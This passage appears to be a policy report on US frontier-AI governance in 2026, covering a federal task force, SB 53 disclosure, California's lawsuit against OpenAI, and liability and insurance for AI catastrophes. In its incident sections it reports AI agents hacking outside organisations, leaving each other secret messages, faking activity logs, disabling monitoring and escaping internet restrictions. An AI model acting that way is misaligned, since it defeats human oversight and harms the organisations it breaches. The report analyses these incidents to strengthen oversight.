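On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

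At its first meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Michael is to develop a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards). Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Accord.

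Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Those agencies can enforce existing laws against fraud or hacking, but they cannot punish a company merely for failing to report an incident unless a law required the report.

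The task force could therefore expire 12 days after the Accord's last announced deadline, before anyone knows much about the audits. Trump could extend it or give the work to another office. One possible successor is a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety standards, which Clayton may let industry leaders set up, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

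Clayton knows this model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Expulsion matters because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar statute, a developer expelled from an AI body could carry on as before.

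| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal basis | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on models above 10^26 operations | Defense Production Act | Commerce Department | Fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, if wilful |
| March 2026 framework | Nothing | None needed for advice to Congress | Nobody | Nothing |
| June 2026 order | Optional access before release | President's authority over agencies | NSA and other agencies | No penalty |
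| White House Accord | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | Companies' consent | Auditors hired by the companies | No penalty in the text |
| Super Intelligence Force | Prompt warning of incidents | President's authority over agencies | The task force | Action only if the company broke another law |

### Developers' own pauses and pledges

Supporters of voluntary action can point out that developers have stopped valuable work without a court order. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around internet restrictions,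 OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported.

No US law clearly required any of this, and a regulator would have struggled to act as fast. But each company decided what to stop and when to resume, and the pauses came after something had gone wrong. Companies can also abandon a promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

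Competition explains much of this reluctance. Suppose a month's pause would save a developer $1 billion in expected legal costs and lost trust. If its rivals also paused, it would lose $500 million in sales, for a net gain of $500 million. If they carried on, it would lose $3 billion in sales, for a net loss of $2 billion. The developer would therefore join a general pause but would not pause alone.

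Rivals that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit output. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. A presidential signature does not protect the companies. The Defense Production Act could solve this problem, because it gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors under set procedures. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

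Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, raise fewer antitrust problems because a company can admit them without coordinating with competitors. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem months before a yearly audit. The value of these pledges depends on whether the evaluators can see everything they ask for and publish what they find without the company dismissing them for it.

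### The SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to write part of this approach into law. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. Under the bill, a company could apply to the White House science office, headed by Michael Kratsios, for a waiver or modification of a federal regulation for an AI product. The company would have to describe the product's risks and how it would reduce them.

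Suppose a company wants an AI system to fly delivery drones, but an aviation rule requires a human pilot. The science office would send the company's waiver request to the Federal Aviation Administration, which would normally have 90 days to decide. If the agency refused, the science office could overrule it. A waiver granted on 1 July 2027 would last two years, and four renewals could extend it to July 2037. Congress would receive yearly reports on the waivers and could use them to decide which rules to change permanently.

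The bill suits AI products in regulated industries, where old rules may needlessly block something useful. It would do much less about catastrophic risk, because no federal statute requires safety tests for frontier models, so there is little to waive. If Congress later passed the FRONTIER Act, developers might seek waivers from its regulations. Congress could prevent that by making those regulations ineligible for waivers.

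### How orders and promises compare with statutes

| | Voluntary commitment | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Days or weeks, but rules made under it take longer | Usually months or years |
| Reach | Companies that sign | Agencies, and companies only where existing law allows | Any company within Congress's constitutional power |
| Penalties | None of its own | Those in existing law | Whatever Congress sets, within constitutional limits |
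| Funding | Companies' money | Money Congress has already provided | Can authorize new money, but still needs an appropriation |
| New president | Companies can keep or drop it | The president can revoke it | Stays in force unless Congress repeals it |

Trump can tell agencies to review models, but he cannot raise CAISI's $10 million budget by executive order. The reviews therefore compete with the agencies' other work for staff.

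Orders can also end just when they begin to produce useful information. Yearly test results become more valuable as they accumulate, because officials can compare each model with earlier ones, but Order 14110 did not last long enough for that. Defenders of executive action can reply that easy revocation also removes bad rules quickly, which is a good argument for trying new reporting forms or test methods by order. But a company deciding whether to build a secure facility over five years needs to know that the rule will still exist when it finishes.

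Another objection is that informal power invites favouritism. When a company has no legal duty, officials can decide privately whether it has cooperated enough. The Justice Department formed its own AI task force in the autumn of 2026, and prosecutors may have to notify it before they seek charges in AI cases, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such a requirement could prevent conflicting cases, but would also give senior appointees an early chance to protect a favoured company or pursue a critic. The task force is also to advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

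Licensing would carry the same danger, but a statute could require officials to give reasons, let companies appeal to a court, and allow state attorneys general to sue when federal officials refused.

The Accord itself states that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Congress could start with a short statute that defines who qualifies as an auditor and borrows the FRONTIER Act's rules on independence, access and publication. The statute could leave the choice of tests to the auditors, which would largely answer the administration's concern about outdated rules.

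## Does disclosure change what developers do?

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act expect companies to be more careful once outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct. Critics expect the laws to produce paperwork that companies write themselves and can revise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

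SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and in that time several developers have admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' computers. The law played little part in revealing those break-ins.

### What developers published before SB 53

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by mid-2024, and Meta followed in February 2025. Twenty companies signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These developers' frameworks predate SB 53, so they are weak evidence that the law changed anything. However, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

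Two studies from that month provide a baseline. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve could have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would accept or specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

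The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The 13 companies scored in 2025 averaged 40 points, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. The researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies, so the drop does not prove that the same firms disclosed less.

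Repeating either study with the same criteria would show whether frameworks and reports have become more specific since the law took effect. But better documents would not prove that companies had become more careful.

Outsiders cannot see some of the most useful documents. On SB 53's default schedule, a large developer would have sent California three quarterly summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally by early October 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but the legislature made them confidential before passing the bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

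### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated the model's cybersecurity risk "high" under the company's own framework. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and called its approach precautionary, according to Fortune (2026).

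The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against any high-risk model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had launched such a model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

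If the rating alone triggered the requirement, OpenAI broke its own framework and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If both conditions had to be met, OpenAI may have complied. OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, but SB 53 has no rule on whether to read an unclear framework for or against the developer. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed.

The episode gives both sides some support. An outside group could check a launch against a published promise, and the promise had legal force it would have lacked a year earlier. But OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to its unclear drafting, which gives other developers little reason to write more precisely.

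### When companies disclosed incidents

AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The table gives the main dates for 2026, with a dash where the published accounts used here give no date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government was told | When the public learned | Reportable under SB 53? |
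|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | – | – | 4 September | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | – | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | State officials say no; arguable |
| OpenAI agents interact unexpectedly with two US agencies' websites | Summer | During a later review | – | Late September | Probably not |
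| OpenAI's internal agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring | – | – | – | Early October | Possibly |
| OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times in testing | – | – | Before 16 November | 16 November | Some may be |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Probably not |
| Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | – | – | Anthropic reported it, date not given | October | Probably not |
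| Meta models enter outside systems | – | – | – | By 9 September | Probably not |

The 80 losses of control include the Hugging Face breach and may include other OpenAI incidents in the table. Google has no row because these accounts describe no incident there, though some may have occurred.

The column for governments is nearly empty. Developers may not have told governments about most of these events, or they may have filed reports that the law keeps confidential. Nobody outside the companies and governments can tell which, so disclosure to governments cannot yet put much public pressure on developers.

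The dates for the Hugging Face break-in are the most complete, partly because the victim announced it. OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. Their report revealed a lot about the agents but much less about what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

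### Which incidents SB 53 covered

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Only the deception ground could have required a report, as in the earlier example of an escaped agent.

METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive their developer. The remaining issue is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and hundreds of agents that could coordinate a cyberattack while hiding their activity look like some evidence that it did. A spokesperson for Snow's office took a narrower view, saying the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity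 incident at an AI company reportable.

A stronger candidate emerged in October, when OpenAI said that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state's lawsuit mentions this disclosure, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agents' behaviour had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk had not increased materially.

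The gap in the law was partly deliberate. In a September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

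### Whether a 72-hour deadline would have helped

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and it told the public on 21 July. If the breach had qualified as a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by 4 August. A 72-hour limit would have required one by 23 July, but the shorter limit would probably have made no difference because OpenAI told the public before either deadline.

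Starting the reporting period earlier could have made a much bigger difference. Under New York's RAISE Act, the period can start before a developer is certain that an incident has occurred. If the irregular activity in May had been enough to start it, OpenAI would have had to file a report by 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack. But an escape that hurt nobody would normally not count as an incident under the New York law either. A 72-hour rule combined with the FRONTIER Act's definition, which covers loss of control without injury, might have produced that early warning.

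A reporting deadline does not help if the developer does not know what its agents have done. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models began breaching other organisations in April and that the company announced this on 30 July. The dates Anthropic published do not show how much of the delay came before it noticed the breaches. California's complaint says OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

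OpenAI has proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach but not an agent that took over a public website without reaching confidential data, so the legislature should replace the "and" in the definition with "or".

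### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach by early September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. He also said his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A coalition of 15 states separately demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

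Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. It says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

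OpenAI says it has been singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and says it will keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. Penalties under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company misleads many people.

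Neither SB 53's reporting duty nor, so far, Bonta's subpoenas have given him a full list of incidents. His office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Publicity seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. After the breach became public, the company paused some training, reviewed its models' past activity and notified affected organisations. On 16 September it published a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain. This supports the idea that outside scrutiny disciplines developers. But the scrutiny began with a victim's announcement and grew through press reports and investigations, and there is no known SB 53 filing.

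### What Anthropic's dropped pledge shows

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

If the pledge had been part of Anthropic's framework under SB 53, continuing to develop a model without adequate safeguards would have been illegal on 23 February but legal on 25 February, after Anthropic changed the pledge. Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the change and its reasons, and the state could not have rejected either.

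The pledge probably had even less legal force than this example suggests. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as voluntary. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and only modest ones in its enforceable framework. SB 53 would still forbid the developer to mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would have risked breaking the law if it had secretly abandoned the pledge while still advertising it.

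A developer can also relax a safeguard without violating its framework if the framework provides for exceptions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Some changes make frameworks stricter, and a law should not hinder them. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A legislature could let companies strengthen a framework immediately but require, say, 60 days' public notice before they weaken one. Customers, employees and officials could then object while the old promise was still binding.

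### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Research on mining shows that disclosure can change conduct. A 2010 US law required mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although these records were already public elsewhere. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these owners' mines with other mines and reported in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in 2017 that the requirement reduced safety citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. However, federal inspectors visit mines regularly, so a mine owner has much less control over its safety record than an AI developer has over its own.

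Researchers could look for a similar effect once the RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. If its shorter deadline changes what developers do, the time between discovering an incident and reporting it should fall. But the largest developers will be subject to both states' laws, so there will be no obvious comparison group like the one in the mining study. The states' anonymised annual summaries may also leave out reporting times.

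The number of incident reports would be weak evidence of whether disclosure changes what developers do, partly because there may be few reports. Suppose developers reported four incidents in 2026 and eight in 2027. If each incident were equally likely to fall in either year, at least eight of the twelve would fall in 2027 by chance about 19% of the time. Even a real increase could come from more honest reporting, better detection of incidents, or more dangerous models.

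A better measure would be the share of incidents discovered by victims or independent researchers that the developer had already reported to the state. If outsiders found 20 incidents in 2026 and developers had already reported five of them, the share would be 25%. A rise to 75% in 2027 would be good evidence that developers were hiding less. The state offices could calculate this share without naming anyone if they also received reports of incidents below the current legal threshold. New York's office could consider asking for those reports under its power to write rules.

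Whether frameworks make developers more careful is harder to measure, because companies seldom announce that they delayed a model to keep a promise. CSIS reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which may help. If evaluators regularly found skipped tests or missing safeguards that a company's own reports had left out, the critics would have a strong case. The supporters would have one if evaluators found few such omissions and could point to launches that companies had delayed to comply with their frameworks.

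## Could liability deter or pay for a catastrophe?

A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit may do least to prevent the largest disasters, and the victims may get little compensation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the law can correct this. He argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, should be the main way to govern frontier AI. He was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use it mainly to fill gaps until regulators act.

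### How limited assets weaken deterrence

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected cost of $100 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in assets would expect to pay only $20 million a year, because it would go bankrupt long before compensating everyone. If a precaution costing $30 million a year halved the risk, it would prevent $50 million a year in expected harm but save the developer only $10 million, so liability alone would not give the developer a financial reason to adopt it.

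| Who bears the cost | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Developer's own $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Insurer providing $80 billion of cover | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The precaution would benefit society by more than it costs, but an uninsured developer would decline it. If the law required the developer to buy $80 billion of cover and the insurer based the premium on risk, the precaution would lower the premium by $40 million, enough to cover its cost. A flat premium would not encourage the precaution, because the developer would pay the same amount with or without it.

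The biggest developers are now worth far more than $20 billion. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Its owners would lose most of that if a disaster destroyed the company, so they have good reason to prevent a $100 billion harm even without insurance. But a pandemic that killed a million Americans would cost about $13 trillion, at roughly the value per life that federal agencies use, and the owners could lose at most about 12% of that.

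Victims could collect much less than the owners lost, because a company's market value falls after a disaster. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at $2.5 billion, listed assets of $50 million to $100 million when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. Zvi estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, but it also had about $800 billion in computing commitments. In a bankruptcy, suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.

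Companies can also keep dangerous work away from their assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins reported in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1990 that small firms had multiplied in industries where workers faced long-term health hazards. They interpreted this as an attempt to avoid liability. A frontier developer would find it harder to separate its work from its assets because training a model takes a lot of money, but it could leave a risky deployment to a thinly funded partner.

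### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add the expected cost of that disaster to the award.

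Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of breaking into a hospital and causing $50 million of harm. The same flaw creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected $100 million a year. The calculation is

punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm ÷ probability of the smaller accident

or $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion. A developer facing a 1% chance of a $10 billion award would expect to pay $100 million a year, as if it were liable for the whole catastrophe.

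A developer might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledged this in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, and answered that the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. In the example, a patch that halved hospital break-ins but left the catastrophic risk unchanged would double the correct award to $20 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages would stay at $100 million.

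The award therefore depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000, the award in the same hospital case would be $100 billion under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second.

There are also legal obstacles:

- Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly blameworthy conduct, while Weil's version would have to apply to less blameworthy developers too.
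- In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. The hospital award would be 200 times the compensation.
- In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe would be outside it.
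- Some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a developer might have to pay the whole award itself.

The 2003 limit is not absolute. In 1993 the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done the plaintiff much more harm. But that case did not concern potential harm to the public.

A legislature could remove the first and last obstacles by statute, but not the constitutional ones. It could avoid those by charging developers a yearly fee based on catastrophic risk, which would not require an accident or a jury. Officials would still have to estimate the risk, but they could use the same method for every developer and revise it each year. Such a fee looks more workable than Weil's version.

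In a February 2026 talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### What RAND found, and the replies

In RAND's 2024 report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that tort law already creates significant legal risk for developers that take inadequate precautions. A developer that skips the industry's best safety practices, such as thorough red-teaming, may increase its exposure to liability. They found much more uncertainty about a developer's liability when someone else misuses its model to cause harm, and states may treat such cases differently.

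Van der Merwe and co-authors similarly argue in Lawfare that the duty to take reasonable care covers how a company develops and stores a system as well as how it releases one. A developer whose model escaped during a test could therefore be liable even if it had sold nothing.

Weil objects that this exposure is limited to the developer's assets, while most of the expected harm exceeds them. Ramakrishnan has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do so. For example, an engineer's memo about a flaw could help prevent a disaster, but it could also become the best evidence against the company.

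Strict liability would reduce this problem, because a developer that had to pay whether or not it knew about a flaw would gain less from not knowing. The memo could still help a victim prove what caused the harm, so Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can solve the problem. A legal duty to run certain tests and report the results would help more, because the developer could not choose to remain ignorant.

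Chen et al. modelled AI products that cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm too large for anyone to pay for. In their model, making companies pay more than the actual damage in ordinary cases, much as Weil proposes, could improve safety. This worked well when research reduced both kinds of risk together. But when research targeted extreme risk specifically, liability could not produce the best outcome, and regulation could do better.

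### What insurers cover and exclude

The earlier calculation required $80 billion of cover. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The example needs 1,600 times as much. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

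Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

Insurers are also removing AI from ordinary business policies. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets them exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but the insurer may not use it. AIG, for instance, told regulators it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had requested. These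 exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but a victim may need to sue such a business if the developer cannot pay.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They could not price a fault in a widely used model that caused thousands of companies to file claims at the same time.

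Insurers can still make developers more careful about everyday failures. They often test a system before they cover it, and they can charge more for a bad result or refuse cover. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million, like a developer with few assets, has little financial reason to consider losses beyond what it would pay. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe costs the insurer an expected $50,000 a year, however large the catastrophe.

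A mandate to buy $80 billion of cover would also be expensive, because the insurer would need access to that much money. Assuming investors wanted a 3% annual return for putting it at risk, they would charge $2.4 billion a year, or 30 times the expected claims.

Some people in the industry want the federal government to cover the largest losses. If it did so without charging, the developer in the example would again save only $10 million by taking the precaution. The government should therefore charge a fee for its guarantee and lower the fee when the developer reduces the risk. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) also wants government help to build an AI insurance market, though mainly to speed up AI adoption.

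### Nuclear liability under the Price–Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when insurers would not fully cover the first commercial nuclear reactors. The Price–Anderson Act, since extended to 2065, requires large reactors to carry private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

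The second layer avoids the cost of keeping billions of dollars ready, because operators pay only after an accident. It has never been tested. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. Such funds can be far too small. Japanese law required cover of 120 billion yen for the Fukushima site, but in 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the 2011 disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times as much. Japan set no limit on the operator's liability, but the company survived only because the state lent it money.

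A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors. If five rivals had to provide the missing $80 billion in the earlier example, each would owe $16 billion. The precaution would save each rival an expected $8 million a year, or $40 million in total, but the developer that had to pay for it would still save only $10 million. The rivals would need some way to inspect that developer and insist on the precaution.

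After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. Its ratings affect what they pay for property insurance. AI developers guard their methods from one another, so they would probably need a neutral inspector. Nuclear safety also depends on federal licences and resident government inspectors, so the Price-Anderson Act's record is weak evidence of how well liability would work without them.

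### What courts have ruled

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, is the best-known American ruling on whether AI is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide shortly after exchanging messages with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected free-speech arguments for dismissing the case, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*.

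Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court determined that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. Her order treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling came before trial and does not bind other courts.

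In January 2026, the companies settled Garcia's case and four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). As a result, no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning. The companies did not immediately disclose the terms, so other developers cannot tell what a similar failure would cost them.

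The next test may come from California, where a San Francisco court is handling twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT together. Five of the eight cases in the original request to combine them involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", and the product-liability claims could fail if the court agrees.

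A related case involves someone harmed by another person's use of AI, as the victims of a catastrophe might be. The estate of Suzanne Adams says ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. His estate has sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a judge let that case continue alongside hers but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

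### Proving that the model caused the harm

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A developer would probably make the first argument if a terrorist used its model to help make a weapon.

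Courts can hold a company liable for making someone else's crime possible if reasonable precautions should have prevented that kind of crime. A developer that had tested whether its model could help someone misuse pathogens could hardly call that misuse unforeseeable.

The victim would still have to show that the attack probably would not have happened without the model. If 2% of would-be attackers succeed unaided and 10% succeed with the model, the model accounts for eight of every ten successes. There is then an 80% chance that it caused a given victim's attack, so the victim should win. If the model raised the success rate only from 2% to 3%, every victim would lose, even though the model had caused a third of the attacks.

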